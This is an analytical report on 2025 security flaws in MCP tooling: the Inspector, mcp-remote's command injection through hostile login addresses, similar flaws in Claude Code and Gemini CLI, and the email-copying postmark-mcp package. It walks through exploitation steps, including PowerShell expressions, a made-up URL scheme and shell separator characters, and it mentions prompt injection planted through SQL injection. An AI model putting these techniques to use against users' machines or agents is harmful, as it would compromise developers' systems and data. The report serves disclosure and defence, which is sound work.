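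In early May, the blog post *MCP* (AtomicByte, 2025) disclosed several flaws in MCP software after a few weeks' wait. According to the post, Anthropic had first shown interest but later marked some of the reports as duplicates, with no date for a fix. On 6 June, Tenable warned Anthropic that a "public resource" about the Inspector flaw was available. Tenable did not name the resource, so it is unclear whether it was this post. Information about the flaw was public for at least a week before the fix.

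#### Who got the credit

The official advisory, as reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), credits only Rémy Marot of Tenable. The Hacker News (2025), however, attributed the research to Oligo and dated the disclosure to April. SOCRadar, a security company, also named Oligo but identified the person who reported the flaw in March only as "a researcher".

The order of publication probably explains this. Oligo published a detailed post on 27 June, with a demonstration and a striking browser angle. Tenable (2025) followed on 9 July, by which time Tenable was complaining that some of the publicity had left it out. Oligo's post mentioned the earlier report towards the end without saying whose it was, but journalists could have asked.

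### Severity, reach and reports of attacks

The flaw's score of 9.4 is on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale. The ratings behind it are all the worst available except the one for user interaction, because the victim has to do something, such as open a page. GitLab scores the flaw 9.6 on the older version 3.1. The two versions calculate scores differently, so a gap of 0.2 between this flaw and another, such as the one in mcp-remote, is little evidence of which is worse.

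Tenable reported that the Inspector was downloaded from npm over 38,000 times a week. Downloads are only a rough guide to the number of users, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, one developer may download it on several machines, and people using a stored copy aren't counted. The figure is still high enough to show that the Inspector was a common tool among people who build MCP servers. Their machines are attractive targets because they tend to hold source code and access keys.

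Counts of exposed Inspectors are harder to interpret. Lumelsky reported finding some that were open to the internet but gave no number. Recorded Future used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 560 Inspectors, mostly in the United States and China, but noted that their versions were unknown. Since newer versions listen only on localhost by default, an Inspector visible to Shodan is probably either old or deliberately exposed. The count also leaves out the larger group at risk, developers who run the Inspector on a laptop behind a router, where Shodan can't detect it but a web page could still reach it.

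The evidence of real attacks is thin and partly contradictory. EIP's *CVE-2025-49596*, an automatically compiled page on the flaw, reports that the security company VulnCheck added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 15 October 2025. The same page shows an assessment from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that marks exploitation as "none". EIP also counts five public exploits, but by its own descriptions only one fits this flaw. Of the other four, two attack a different product, one is a training exercise about another kind of flaw, and one only checks whether an Inspector is vulnerable.

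CrowdSec collects reports of attacks across its users' networks. Its *MCP Inspector* (2025) describes automated attempts to exploit the flaw by attackers who scan the whole internet. CrowdSec has tracked the flaw since September 2025, but the page lists only one attacking address, first seen in January 2026. Its example is a request to run `echo`, a harmless command that repeats text. Recorded Future's tool for detecting vulnerable Inspectors sends the same command, so some of what CrowdSec counts as exploitation may be people checking for the flaw, with or without good intentions.

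None of these sources names a victim. People have likely probed for vulnerable Inspectors over the internet, and some may have broken in. Internet-wide monitoring would reveal little about whether anyone has used the attack through a web page, because that attack's request never leaves the developer's own computer.

EIP's list includes a different product, MCPJam Inspector, a similarly named testing tool not made by Anthropic. It had much the same weakness, a program that ran commands without authentication and listened on every network interface. CrowdSec saw attempts to exploit it from mid-February 2026, eight months after Anthropic fixed its own Inspector. Version 1.4.3 of MCPJam Inspector fixed the flaw.

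### Other flaws in first-party tools

A tool published by Anthropic is unlikely to be malicious, but it can still contain ordinary mistakes. Around the time of the Inspector disclosure, the security company Trend Micro described a flaw in Anthropic's MCP server for SQLite, a widely used database program. The Hacker News reported that the server was vulnerable to SQL injection, an old kind of bug in which text meant as data changes the command sent to the database. An attacker could use it for prompt injection by planting instructions that an AI agent would later read and follow.

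That server was not fixed. It was only an example for developers to learn from, and it had been archived since 29 May 2025, with no further patches planned. But people had made more than 5,000 copies of the project by then, and whoever maintains each copy has to fix it.

The Inspector later had another serious flaw. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package*, a malicious MCP server could answer a connection with a crafted redirect that placed a script inside the Inspector's own page. The script could then use the proxy to run commands on the developer's machine. A session token offers little protection against this, because the script runs in the page that holds the token. Developers were at risk only if they connected the Inspector to a server they didn't trust, but examining such servers is a natural use of the tool. Version 0.16.6 fixed this flaw,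 so developers still using 0.14.1 remained exposed.

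## The remote-code-execution flaw in mcp-remote, July 2025

On 9 July 2025, JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a relay program that lets MCP clients that support only local servers use remote ones. A hostile server could use the flaw to run commands on the computer of anyone who connected to it. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixes it.

The vulnerable program, mcp-remote, ran on the user's own machine and connected to a server run by the attacker, which sent the attack in its reply. The Inspector flaw worked in the other direction, with a web page sending a command to a program that was waiting for commands. In mcp-remote, the command ran during login, without involving a model and before the client had received any tools to call, so an approval box for tool calls could not have stopped it.

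### Why people ran mcp-remote

DepScope's package statistics page for mcp-remote dates its first release to 17 March 2025. Popular clients could not yet log in to remote servers, so almost no one could use a server that required a login. Users could solve this by adding one line to a client's configuration file, naming mcp-remote and the server's address.

The early README for *mcp-remote* called the program a working proof of concept that "should be considered experimental" and told users to remove it once their client supported remote servers. It also said remote servers were attractive because people could use them without running somebody else's code on their laptops. The flaw removed that advantage by letting a remote server run arbitrary code on the laptop.

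On 25 March, Cloudflare (2025), a company that hosts and protects websites, launched a service for building remote MCP servers. The launch post by Irvine-Broque, Kozlov and Maddern, *Build and deploy Remote Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers to Cloudflare*, presented mcp-remote as one of the service's four new parts. Glen Maddern is also mcp-remote's main maintainer. Cloudflare's *Test a Remote MCP Server* then gave instructions for using mcp-remote with Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf. Auth0, which sells login systems, gave similar instructions in its own guide and described mcp-remote as a way to reach a remote server securely.

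None of these guides repeated the README's warning or named a version in its sample lines. A developer who followed one had a recommendation from a well-known company, which most npm packages lack. But the Cloudflare and Auth0 guides explained how to make a connection work, and they give no sign that either company had reviewed the program's code for safety.

### The login sequence

MCP's login rules let a client find the login page by itself, so the user has to supply only the server's address. The official MCP software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code for the protocol, does much of the work. JFrog traced the sequence through the code of mcp-remote and the TypeScript version of the SDK:

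1. The user adds the server's address to the configuration and restarts the client, which starts mcp-remote. It contacts the server, and the server replies with an error code that means a login is necessary.
2. The SDK requests a short file from a fixed location on the server. One entry in the file, `authorization_endpoint`, gives the address of the login page.
3. The SDK registers mcp-remote with the server as a client.
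4. The SDK converts the login address into a standard web-address format and adds some details of the request to the end.
5. mcp-remote passes the finished address to an npm package named open, which asks the operating system to open it. The user's browser appears, showing the login page.
6. The user logs in, and the browser sends mcp-remote a code that it can exchange for an access token.

A hostile server can behave normally until it supplies the login address. Instead of a web page's address, it sends one that makes the user's computer start a program. The program starts when mcp-remote passes that address to `open`, before the user can enter a password or refuse permission. The user only has to add the server and start the client for the attack to work.

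Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* explains that MCP's rules, as revised in June 2025, let a server refer the client to a separate login system. Many companies keep their logins on a separate site anyway. If mcp-remote had required the login page and the MCP server to be on the same site, it would have blocked legitimate servers without protecting users, because an attacker could have put the hostile address on the same site as the MCP server.

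### From an address to a command on Windows

To open an address on Windows, the open package started PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, and gave it a short command containing the address. PowerShell can evaluate an expression inside text before using the text, so if an address contained an expression, PowerShell ran the expression as a command before trying to open the result.

JFrog's researchers needed more than one attempt to get full control. They first used an address for a file on the user's own disk, which made Windows start the calculator, a harmless program commonly used in such demonstrations. An attacker could start any installed program this way but could not give it instructions, which JFrog considered too limited to be useful. The researchers then tried an address for a program on another machine, which also ran, but only after Windows displayed a security warning.

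Next, JFrog's researchers embedded a PowerShell expression in an otherwise ordinary-looking web address. This ran a program, but commands that needed several words failed because web addresses can't contain spaces. The SDK's conversion either rejected an address with spaces or replaced them with a code. The researchers then found that the conversion left spaces unchanged when the address began with a made-up scheme, the part before the colon where "https" normally goes. This let them run a complete command of their choice, which they demonstrated by making the computer write a new file to its disk.

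The conversion was meant to put addresses into a standard form. It hindered the researchers by accident, which may be why one unusual kind of address could bypass it.

### Why macOS and Linux were less exposed

On macOS and Linux, open passes the address directly to the system's program for opening files and links. It doesn't start a shell (a program, like PowerShell, that interprets text as commands), so an expression inside the address remains ordinary text. A hostile server could still start a program already on the machine by supplying the address of a file, but it had little control over what that program did.

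JFrog said full command execution on macOS and Linux "may be achievable" with further research, so users of those systems also had reason to update. Obsidian Security later described the same weakness in other clients and noted that macOS runs one type of script file without asking the user first. An attacker would still need to get such a file onto the machine or make it reachable from there.

### Where the fault lay

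The hostile address passed through the SDK, then mcp-remote, then the `open` package, and none of them checked it properly. The CVE catalogue lists the flaw under mcp-remote, which seems right, although the SDK and `open` made the mistake easier to make and more harmful.

The SDK checked only that the login address was a well-formed URL, and the address of a file on the user's disk also passes that check. Its developers knew the address was for a login page, which is a web page, so the SDK could have rejected any address that did not begin with http or https. But they could not know how each application would open the address. A web application opens it in a new browser window, where a PowerShell expression does nothing.

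The README for npm's *open* package makes no security guarantee and tells developers to clean untrusted input before passing it in. It also describes the package as a way to open "URLs, files, executables". Starting the calculator from a file address was therefore documented behavior, and the mistake was to pass the package an untrusted address.

The PowerShell expression is harder to excuse, because a developer who asks a package to open a web address would not expect part of the address to run as a command. The GitHub user tripodsan had reported this behaviour in *OS command injection on windows when opening urls* and argued that the package should neutralise such text. The package's maintainer replied that making it entirely secure was almost impossible, but offered to accept improvements from others. That exchange was more than a year old by April 2025, so it predates mcp-remote.

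A volunteer maintainer has no obligation to make a fix, and the README's warning was honest. But a warning works only if developers read it, and many developers use the package. Socket's *open* shows 79 million downloads a week in 2026, with the same warning still in place. CIRCL's *Command Injection in open* (2019) records a similar flaw in versions before 6.0.0, after which a different package took over the name. The older package also carried a warning to treat a call to open like running a command directly.

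Only the developers of mcp-remote could see both parts of the problem, because their program fetched the address from a remote machine and used a package they had chosen to open it. Checking the address before passing it to the `open` package would have protected users regardless of what the SDK accepted or how `open` worked on Windows.

DepScope lists the packages `open` and `strict-url-sanitise` among mcp-remote's current dependencies. Cloudflare created `strict-url-sanitise` to reject dangerous addresses, according to Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025). The two dependencies suggest that mcp-remote still uses `open` and that the repair was to clean the address first.

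The fix was available before most people heard of the flaw. Snyk's *mcp-remote@0.1.4 vulnerabilities* indicates that version 0.1.18, two releases after the fixed one, came out around 7 July. JFrog thanked Maddern for a prompt fix but did not say when it had contacted him, so his response time can't be compared with the 79 days Anthropic took to fix the Inspector. Anyone whose configuration named an affected version still had to change it by hand.

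### Two ways to reach a victim

JFrog described two attack scenarios. In one, the user connects mcp-remote to a server that is malicious from the start or that an attacker has hijacked. The user might have copied the address from a tutorial or a list of useful servers. A hijacked server is more worrying because the user may have checked it carefully and used it for months before it was hijacked. The attacker would need the server to require a new login, which it can presumably do by rejecting the old one.

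In the other scenario, a user connects over plain HTTP to a legitimate server on a local network, such as a company network. Because plain HTTP is unencrypted, an attacker on the same network can intercept the connection and replace the server's reply with a malicious one. JFrog called this likely, because people tend to trust servers on their own network and connect to them without encryption.

mcp-remote had a safeguard against this that JFrog's post does not mention. A code change titled *add --allow-http flag* shows that the program already refused plain HTTP addresses other than the user's own machine, and the change lets users override the refusal with a special setting. In versions with this check, the local-network attack works only against people who have switched it off. A later README, *MCP Remote*, recommends doing so only on private networks where no one can intercept traffic.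 Some companies will have used the setting on internal networks that were less private than they thought, but the scenario seems less common than JFrog implied.

Cloudflare's sample lines for Claude Desktop and Windsurf also used plain HTTP addresses. With the check in place, a reader who copied them would have seen an error message and probably switched to HTTPS.

HTTPS encrypts the connection and confirms that the server owns its web address. This stops the attacker on the local network but not a malicious server, which can also use HTTPS. JFrog therefore advised people to use HTTPS and to connect only to servers they trusted.

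### The "real-world scenario" and the evidence of attacks

JFrog wrote that its work was the first to achieve full remote code execution "in a real-world scenario" on a client's machine through an untrusted remote MCP server. The flaw was in a widely used program, and the attack worked with an ordinary configuration. But JFrog ran the hostile server itself and reported no attack on anyone else in its post.

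Later summaries blurred this distinction. PT Security's *PT-2025-28894 · Unknown · Mcp-Remote* (2025), which credits JFrog's Or Peles with the discovery, calls the flaw the first documented real-world case of remote code execution in the MCP ecosystem. A reader could easily take that to mean someone had used the flaw against a victim. The claim that it was the first is also doubtful, because Oligo had published its working attack on the Inspector in June.

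MITRE's CVE record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made the assessment 24 minutes after the record appeared. The rating shows that CISA knew of no attacks at publication, as expected for a flaw that had only just become public.

GCVE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), a copy of the record with data from late 2026, still contains the same assessment. The assessment has its original date, so the copy does not show that anyone reviewed it again. The copy also gives a score of 0.77 from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model that estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The score is higher than those of more than 99 per cent of scored flaws, which is a reason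 to update but does not show that an attack has occurred.

JFrog itself rated the flaw 9.6 on the CVSS 3.1 scale. The score partly reflects a judgement that the flaw affects the rest of the computer as well as mcp-remote, which CVSS calls a change of scope. Without the change of scope, the standard formula gives 8.8, just below the critical range. One could argue for the lower score because mcp-remote already runs with the user's full permissions. The choice of score doesn't change the danger to someone who connects to a hostile server.

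#### How many people had it

The usual measure of the flaw's reach is mcp-remote's download count, about 437,000. PT Security's entry and RedGem's *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads*, a repost of a news report, include this figure, but JFrog's post does not. If it covers every download from the first release in March to the disclosure in July, the average is roughly 27,000 a week.

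As with the Inspector, downloads are only a rough guide to the number of users, and some may have been of unaffected versions. Many users also connected only to servers run by companies they already dealt with. To reach those users, an attacker would have had to hijack one of those servers or intercept the connection.

mcp-remote was supposed to become unnecessary once clients could connect to remote servers directly. By July 2025, Cursor, Windsurf and, for paying customers, Claude Desktop could do this. But Snyk's *mcp-remote vulnerabilities* lists 226,581 weekly downloads in May 2026, about eight times the earlier average. The later README still describes the program as experimental.

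### The same mistake in other clients

JFrog warned that similar flaws might turn up elsewhere as clients added their own support for remote servers. Veria Labs, a security company, reported its first such case to Cloudflare on 19 June 2025, before JFrog's disclosure, and published its findings in September. Obsidian Security reported similar flaws to several companies between June and August. Every client that supported MCP logins needed code to open an address chosen by the server, and many developers wrote that code within the same few months.

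| Client | What a hostile login address could do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| use-mcp, Cloudflare's library for web applications | Run a script in the application's page and take over the user's session | Cloudflare released a fix on 30 June 2025 |
| MCP Inspector | Run a script in the Inspector's page, then commands on the computer | Anthropic published CVE-2025-58444 and changed the SDK |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent | Run commands on Windows | Anthropic stopped using a shell to open addresses |
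| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent | Run commands on Windows | Google replaced the open package with its own code |
| Cherry Studio, a desktop AI application | Run commands on Windows | Its developers fixed CVE-2025-54074 |
| VS Code and Windsurf, code editors | Open files on the user's computer, including programs | Obsidian Security reports fixes by most vendors, without details for these two |
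| Smithery, Lutra and Glue, web services | Run a script in the service's page, with access to the user's data or session | All three companies fixed their services |

For the Inspector, the table lists the later flaw, which version 0.16.6 fixed. In Veria Labs' attack, the script read the session token from the page's URL and used it to send commands to the proxy.

Claude Code was vulnerable even though its developers had thought about the problem. Version 1.0.53 accepted a login address only if it began with http or https, which would have stopped several of JFrog's attempts. But on Windows it passed the address to the old command prompt, where a particular character marks the start of a second command. Veria Labs added that character and a program's name to the end of a normal web address, and the program ran.

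Anthropic's next version used PowerShell instead, which had the same weakness as the open package, and Veria Labs adapted its attack. The researchers also disguised the command so that it contained no spaces, so they did not need JFrog's made-up scheme. Anthropic finally passed the address straight to a Windows component that opens links, which left no shell to run an injected command.

Gemini CLI had used the `open` package, so the attack on the PowerShell version of Claude Code worked against it unchanged. Google's replacement still used PowerShell but escaped the quotation marks in URLs so that PowerShell would treat them as ordinary text. Veria Labs said this worked but was "not a very robust fix". The criticism is fair, because code that cleans text for a shell must handle every character with a special meaning, as Anthropic had just discovered.

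Two of the products that Veria Labs tested withstood the attack. ChatGPT passed the hostile address to the browser much as use-mcp did, but OpenAI's pages had a content security policy, which tells the browser which scripts it may run, and the browser blocked the script. Claude's web application sent the user to the address through a redirect from Anthropic's server, and browsers don't run script addresses received through a redirect. Both protections are ordinary web security measures that worked without anyone having to foresee this attack.

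### How far the repairs went

Anthropic changed the TypeScript SDK to reject login addresses with certain dangerous schemes. Veria Labs considered this the most important fix and wrote that it had instantly improved security across the whole ecosystem. One repair in a shared library can do more than a dozen separate ones, but the improvement wasn't instant, because each client has to include the new SDK in a release and each user has to install that release.

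A list of forbidden schemes also blocks only those that developers thought to include. JFrog's strongest attack used a nonexistent scheme, which nobody would have listed. Obsidian Security recommends accepting only http and https, which would have blocked that attack. Claude Code shows that this rule is still not enough if the client then passes the address to a shell, so developers also need a way of opening the address that cannot interpret it as a command.

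Obsidian Security also wanted the MCP specification to give clearer guidance on handling login URLs, because developers had been copying unsafe code from open-source examples. Developers could have ignored that guidance, but it would have reached those who never read the warning in the README of the `open` package.

These repairs stop a login address from running a command, but a hostile server can still send the user to an ordinary web page that imitates a familiar login page. Obsidian Security points out that people are likely to trust the page because they already trust the server that sent them there. Checking the form of the address can't catch this, so the user has to notice the wrong name in the browser's address bar before typing a password.

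## postmark-mcp, the package that copied users' emails, September 2025

An npm package called postmark-mcp let AI applications send email. From version 1.0.16, it also sent a hidden copy of most of those emails to an outside address. The security company Koi reported this on 25 September 2025 and called it the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world.

Somebody put harmful code in postmark-mcp and published it on npm, where anyone could install it. In the three earlier cases, researchers found weaknesses in legitimate software and demonstrated the attacks themselves. The postmark-mcp code is public and easy to read, so there is little doubt about what it did. The number of people affected is much less certain, and the figures most news reports repeated are probably too high.

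### Copied code under a free name

Postmark is an email delivery service owned by ActiveCampaign that businesses use to send password resets, receipts and newsletters. In 2025 Postmark released an experimental MCP server on GitHub with four tools. Two sent email, one listed the customer's email templates, and one fetched delivery statistics.

The server's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Postmark MCP Server* reproduces, had instructions for downloading the code from GitHub and installing it from there. Postmark said after the incident that it had never published the server on npm. The name `postmark-mcp` was therefore free, and people used to installing MCP servers with a one-line npx command could easily have mistaken a package of that name for the official one.

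The npm account that published postmark-mcp had no connection with Postmark. According to The Hacker News, its holder uploaded the package on 15 September and maintained 31 others. Semgrep, which sells code scanning, notes in *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) that the account was not new and that its linked GitHub profile looked like a genuine developer's.

The copied files still credited the Postmark employee who had created the original, so a user who looked up the author before installing would have found a real Postmark employee. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) lists the employee's name among the known facts about the package without explaining it, so a hurried reader could take it for the attacker's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* makes clear that the employee's project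 and the malicious package were separate.

### The added line

Snyk printed the full code of version 1.0.18, the last known release. In that version, an ordinary email went out like this:

1. The model calls the tool `sendEmail` with a recipient, a subject and the text. It can also supply a few optional details, such as a sender's address or links to attachments. The tool has no argument for a blind copy.
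2. The server builds the message that it will hand to Postmark. It fills in the model's values and adds some settings of its own, including a `Bcc` field with a fixed outside address.
3. The server sends the message to Postmark with the user's access key, and Postmark delivers it.
4. The server returns a short text to the model, which confirms that the email has gone out and gives its ID, recipient and subject.

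A blind copy (Bcc) goes to an extra person whom the other recipients can't see, so the people who received these emails had no reason to be suspicious. Neither did the sender, since even a user who read the approval box carefully would have seen the right recipient and text. The outside address was also missing from the call the model wrote and the result it received. The server's own log recorded only each email's recipient, subject and message ID.

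In the GitHub demonstration, the last approval box would have given the attack away. The approval boxes for postmark-mcp contained nothing to refuse.

Snyk describes the blind copy as the only notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. Its excerpt of the change also includes a harmless line that directs replies to the sender, and it isn't clear whether that line was new too. The package file printed with the code gives the version as 1.0.14, which Snyk does not explain. Neither point casts much doubt on the `Bcc` line, which Koi had already found in 1.0.16.

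### Why blocking the address would not have helped

The code never contacts the outside domain. It sends Postmark one message with two recipients, and Postmark's servers deliver both copies. Blocking the domain on the user's machine or company network would therefore not have stopped the copying, although Snyk's immediate advice included such a block. This conclusion is inferred from the code, and neither Snyk nor Koi reports testing it.

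A company's own mail filter would probably have missed the copies too, because they left from Postmark's servers rather than the company's. Postmark keeps a suppression list of addresses to which it will not deliver a customer's mail, and says entries can be manual. A customer could presumably have blocked the copies by adding the outside address to the list in its Postmark account, but only after finding out what the address was.

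Postmark processed every copy, so the theft left a record in users' Postmark logs. Koi and Snyk both advised users to search those logs for the outside address.

### Which emails it copied

The added line that copied emails was in only one of the package's two sending tools, although Koi wrote that the package copied every email. The other tool, `sendEmailWithTemplate`, fills in a prepared layout with details such as a customer's name. It had no `Bcc` field in version 1.0.18, so emails sent from a template went only to their intended recipients.

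The package also handled only emails that an AI application sent through it. A website that uses Postmark for password resets would normally contact Postmark directly, without an MCP server, and emails sent that way were not exposed. Koi's list of stolen material includes password resets, invoices and internal memos. An agent could have sent any of these with `sendEmail`, but no one has shown that an agent did.

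The package also could not read anyone's inbox, since none of its four tools fetched incoming mail. The added command did not let the server reset passwords or give it access to all emails, although Infosecurity Magazine reported that it did both. Whoever received the copied emails could have used a password reset link in one of them to take over an account, which may be what Koi's researcher meant.

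The outsider received the full text of every email sent through `sendEmail`, along with any attachments, which the server downloaded and added to the same message.

The package could have done far more harm, because it held the user's Postmark key and, like any local server, could have read the user's files and the keys of other services. The code of version 1.0.18 doesn't send the Postmark key anywhere but Postmark. Snyk still told users to replace the key, which was sensible because an untrustworthy program had held it.

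### Two days of clean releases

Most accounts describe a patient attacker. Koi writes that the package worked flawlessly for fifteen versions while developers recommended it to their teams, and warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. Postmark also said the attacker built trust over fifteen versions.

Koi's post gives no release dates. Snyk dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. The Hacker News also gives 17 September for version 1.0.16, the first to blind-copy users' emails, so all the clean versions came out within about two days.

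The security company ReversingLabs keeps its own records of npm packages, which agree with these dates. Its *postmark-mcp v1.0.9*, in a copy from 29 September, lists that version as 14 days old, which puts its release on 15 September. Its *postmark-mcp v1.0.18*, from around the same time, lists the last release as 12 days old.

Developers did not have months to test the package in daily work or build much confidence in it. The quick succession of versions could mean either that the publisher was fixing problems in a new package or that someone was raising the version number to make it look mature.

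Users who trusted the package probably did so because of Postmark's name, the copied code or the publisher's older work, since the package's own record was too short to judge it by. Even a user who had read all the code on 16 September could have been running the malicious version a day later if their npx command didn't pin a version. According to the paper *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), running the latest version was common practice.

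The postmark-mcp package did not have a long clean history, though Koi is right that a package with one can turn malicious. At most eight days, not months, passed between the release of version 1.0.16 and the package's disappearance from npm, but existing installations could continue copying emails after that.

### The estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Koi, which presented it as a guess. Koi assumed that 20 per cent of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and took that to mean about 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the outsider would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily.

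The multiplication is correct, but the starting figure is misleading. Koi wrote that people downloaded the package 1,500 times "every single week", but it had been on npm for only about ten days, and The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. The weekly figure therefore covers almost the whole life of the package, and there was no steady stream of new users.

Many of those downloads were probably automatic. Build systems inflate any package's count, and npm's *numeric precision matters*, a post from the registry's old blog, also lists mirrors (machines that keep copies of the registry) and robots that download every package for analysis. Dozens of servers copy a package as soon as it is published. A mirror downloads each version once, usually on the day of its release.

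Automated downloads matter more than usual for postmark-mcp because its publisher released many versions quickly. If every number from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 appeared on npm, there were 19 releases, and the 1,643 downloads average about 86 per release. Mirrors and bots might account for most of those. The package may have had a few hundred human users or only a handful, and the download count is not enough to tell which.

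Koi's other assumptions have no stated basis. One organisation can download a package several times, and a user might send a few test emails and then stop using the tool. Some downloads were of the clean versions. Dave Ferguson, a product director at ReversingLabs, noted in a company article that even the genuine project had only two stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like.

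Later reports made the numbers less reliable. Infosecurity Magazine changed the 1,500 weekly downloads to 15,000 users but kept the figure of 300 affected organisations, although 20 per cent of 15,000 is 3,000. Digitpatrox's *Unofficial Postmark MCP npm silently stole users’ emails*, a repost of a BleepingComputer news report, attributes around 1,500 downloads to the malicious version alone. That would leave fewer than 150 for all the clean versions, so the reporter may have reused Koi's weekly figure.

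### What the deletion suggests about the number of users

By 25 September the package was no longer on npm. Koi and BleepingComputer report that the publisher deleted it, and npm's deletion rules allow a rough check of the download figures.

npm lets owners delete a package during its first 72 hours if no other package depends on it. After that, they can delete it only if it has no dependents, has a single owner and had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. npm introduced these conditions in January 2020 (npm, 2020), and *package deletion policies*, a guide from OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, still listed the 300-download limit in 2025.

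postmark-mcp was about ten days old when it disappeared, so the stricter conditions applied. ReversingLabs' records show no dependents and a single contributor. But a package with 1,500 downloads in the past week would have been five times over the limit, and the publisher could not have deleted it without npm's help.

The reports can all be true if most of the downloads came in the first three days, when each new release attracted mirrors and robots. The week before the deletion began at about the time of the last release, so it would have missed that burst. On this reading, the package had fewer than 300 downloads in its final week, and Koi's own method then gives much smaller results:

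| Step in the estimate | With 1,500 weekly downloads | With the limit of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using it (20 per cent) | 300 | 60 |
| Emails copied daily, at 10 per organisation | 3,000 | 600 |
| Emails copied daily, at 50 per organisation | 15,000 | 3,000 |

The figures in the last column are upper limits, but they depend on Koi's guesses about active use and daily emails. The check is also valid only if the publisher deleted the package. Koi had reported it to npm as well, and Snyk wrote only that it had "likely" been removed on detection. If npm's staff removed it, the 300-download limit did not apply, and the number of users can't be inferred from the deletion.

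### Detection and the copies left behind

Koi found the blind copy because its monitoring system flagged a change in the behaviour of version 1.0.16, and its researchers then read the code. Koi says the system caught the change "the moment" it appeared, which would have been 17 September, eight days before the public report. Koi doesn't say when its researchers looked at the alert, so it is unclear how long they knew about the problem before the report. Koi sells this monitoring, but it does appear to have made the discovery itself, and Snyk's advisory credits Koi's technology chief, Idan Dardikman.

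Security databases listed the package a day later. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) marks it as malicious from version 1.0.16. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) gives the same range and notes that no CVE number is available.

ReversingLabs' automated system also marked version 1.0.9 as malware, but that release predates the line that copied emails, and the same record lists no evidence of tampering in it. The label is not evidence that the copying began before version 1.0.16, although it is reasonable to distrust everything from a publisher who has shipped a backdoor.

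The publisher did not reply when Koi asked for an explanation. According to Digitpatrox's repost, BleepingComputer also wrote to the publisher, and the package disappeared the following day. Koi thought the publisher wanted to erase the evidence, but Koi had saved the code and Snyk published it.

Deleting a package from npm doesn't remove it from the computers that already have it. An MCP client could still start its stored version whenever the user opened the application, and that version would still copy every ordinary email to the outside address. Koi was right to warn about this but went too far in saying that every download was still compromised, since many were probably never used. On a new computer, the same npx command should have failed because the package was no longer available to download.

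Users had to remove the package from the client's configuration themselves and delete the stored copy. They had to do this before replacing their Postmark key, because the malicious package would have received any new key entered in the same configuration. They also needed to change any passwords or keys they had sent by email while the package was running.

### Victims, motive and identity

Neither Koi nor Postmark has named a victim or said how many emails the outsider received. Postmark could probably count them, since its own servers delivered the copies to a single known address. In its statement, Postmark told customers to check their logs and said that its services "remain secure and unaffected". That is true in the sense that nobody broke into them, but they did deliver the stolen emails, because the instructions came with a valid customer key.

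The motive is also unknown. Koi suggested money trouble, an offer from a criminal or curiosity about whether it would work, but said it was guessing. Ferguson thought the attack might have been a test, given how few people used the genuine project. Semgrep considered a broad attempt meant to go unnoticed and a search for specific emails from one user, and concluded that the motive will probably never be known.

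The copied emails went to a domain that was easy to connect to the developer's account, which was strangely careless for a planned theft. Koi thought the domain looked like another of the developer's side projects, and Infosecurity Magazine found that it displayed a shop for Paris-themed gifts. One innocent explanation is that the developer copied himself in on test emails and forgot to remove the line, but the line was still there in 1.0.18, and the publisher did not offer this explanation when asked. OSV and Snyk both class the package as malicious, and users' emails were exposed whether or not the copying was deliberate.

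Koi described the publisher as a software engineer who worked under his real name. The public evidence connects the added line to an npm account and a domain but does not prove who wrote it. Attackers sometimes take over the accounts of honest developers, and Koi did not say in its report whether it had ruled this out. Even if the deletion came from the publisher's account, it shows only that whoever controlled the account then wanted the package gone. Snyk advised people to consider removing the account's other packages as a precaution, but did not report a backdoor in any of them.

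### Whether MCP was to blame

Koi concluded that MCP's "entire model" is fundamentally broken. It argued that an AI assistant will use a tool hundreds of times without checking whether something is wrong, that MCP has no sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach), and that companies don't review MCP servers the way they review other suppliers. BeyondMachines' *first malicious mcp server discovered stealing data from ai powered email systems* went further and advised anyone considering an MCP server not to use one.

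Snyk disagreed, calling the blind copy a backdoor in code rather than an attack on an "AI-native workflow", such as one that manipulates a model through its prompts. Semgrep similarly described the attack as a familiar supply-chain method applied to MCP, which it called simple, rather than insecure, by design.

The code supports Snyk and Semgrep's view. The same line in an ordinary npm library that an online shop used to send receipts would have sent every receipt to an outsider. The shop's software would have called the library thousands of times a day, and nobody would have checked each email. Most business software runs this way, although Dhaval Shah of ReversingLabs argues that MCP servers are different because a single bad line can run hundreds of times a day without human review.

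The model received no information about the copy, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have sent the email. Koi claims that an AI will copy everything to a random address if it gets instructions from a tool to do so. That can happen in a prompt injection attack, but postmark-mcp gave the model no such instructions.

A sandbox would have made little difference, because the server had to reach Postmark to do its job and the blind copy travelled over the same connection. A sandbox could have protected the user's files and the keys of other services, but this package did not touch those.

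Koi's argument about how people install MCP servers is stronger. Security tools check a software project's list of dependencies, which includes the libraries it uses. But an npx line in Claude Desktop's configuration is on one person's computer, where the company may never look. Snyk's own advice shows the gap, since its standard scan finds postmark-mcp if a project lists it as a dependency. Many users may also be unable to judge the code, since Postmark presented its original server as something both marketers and developers could use without writing code.

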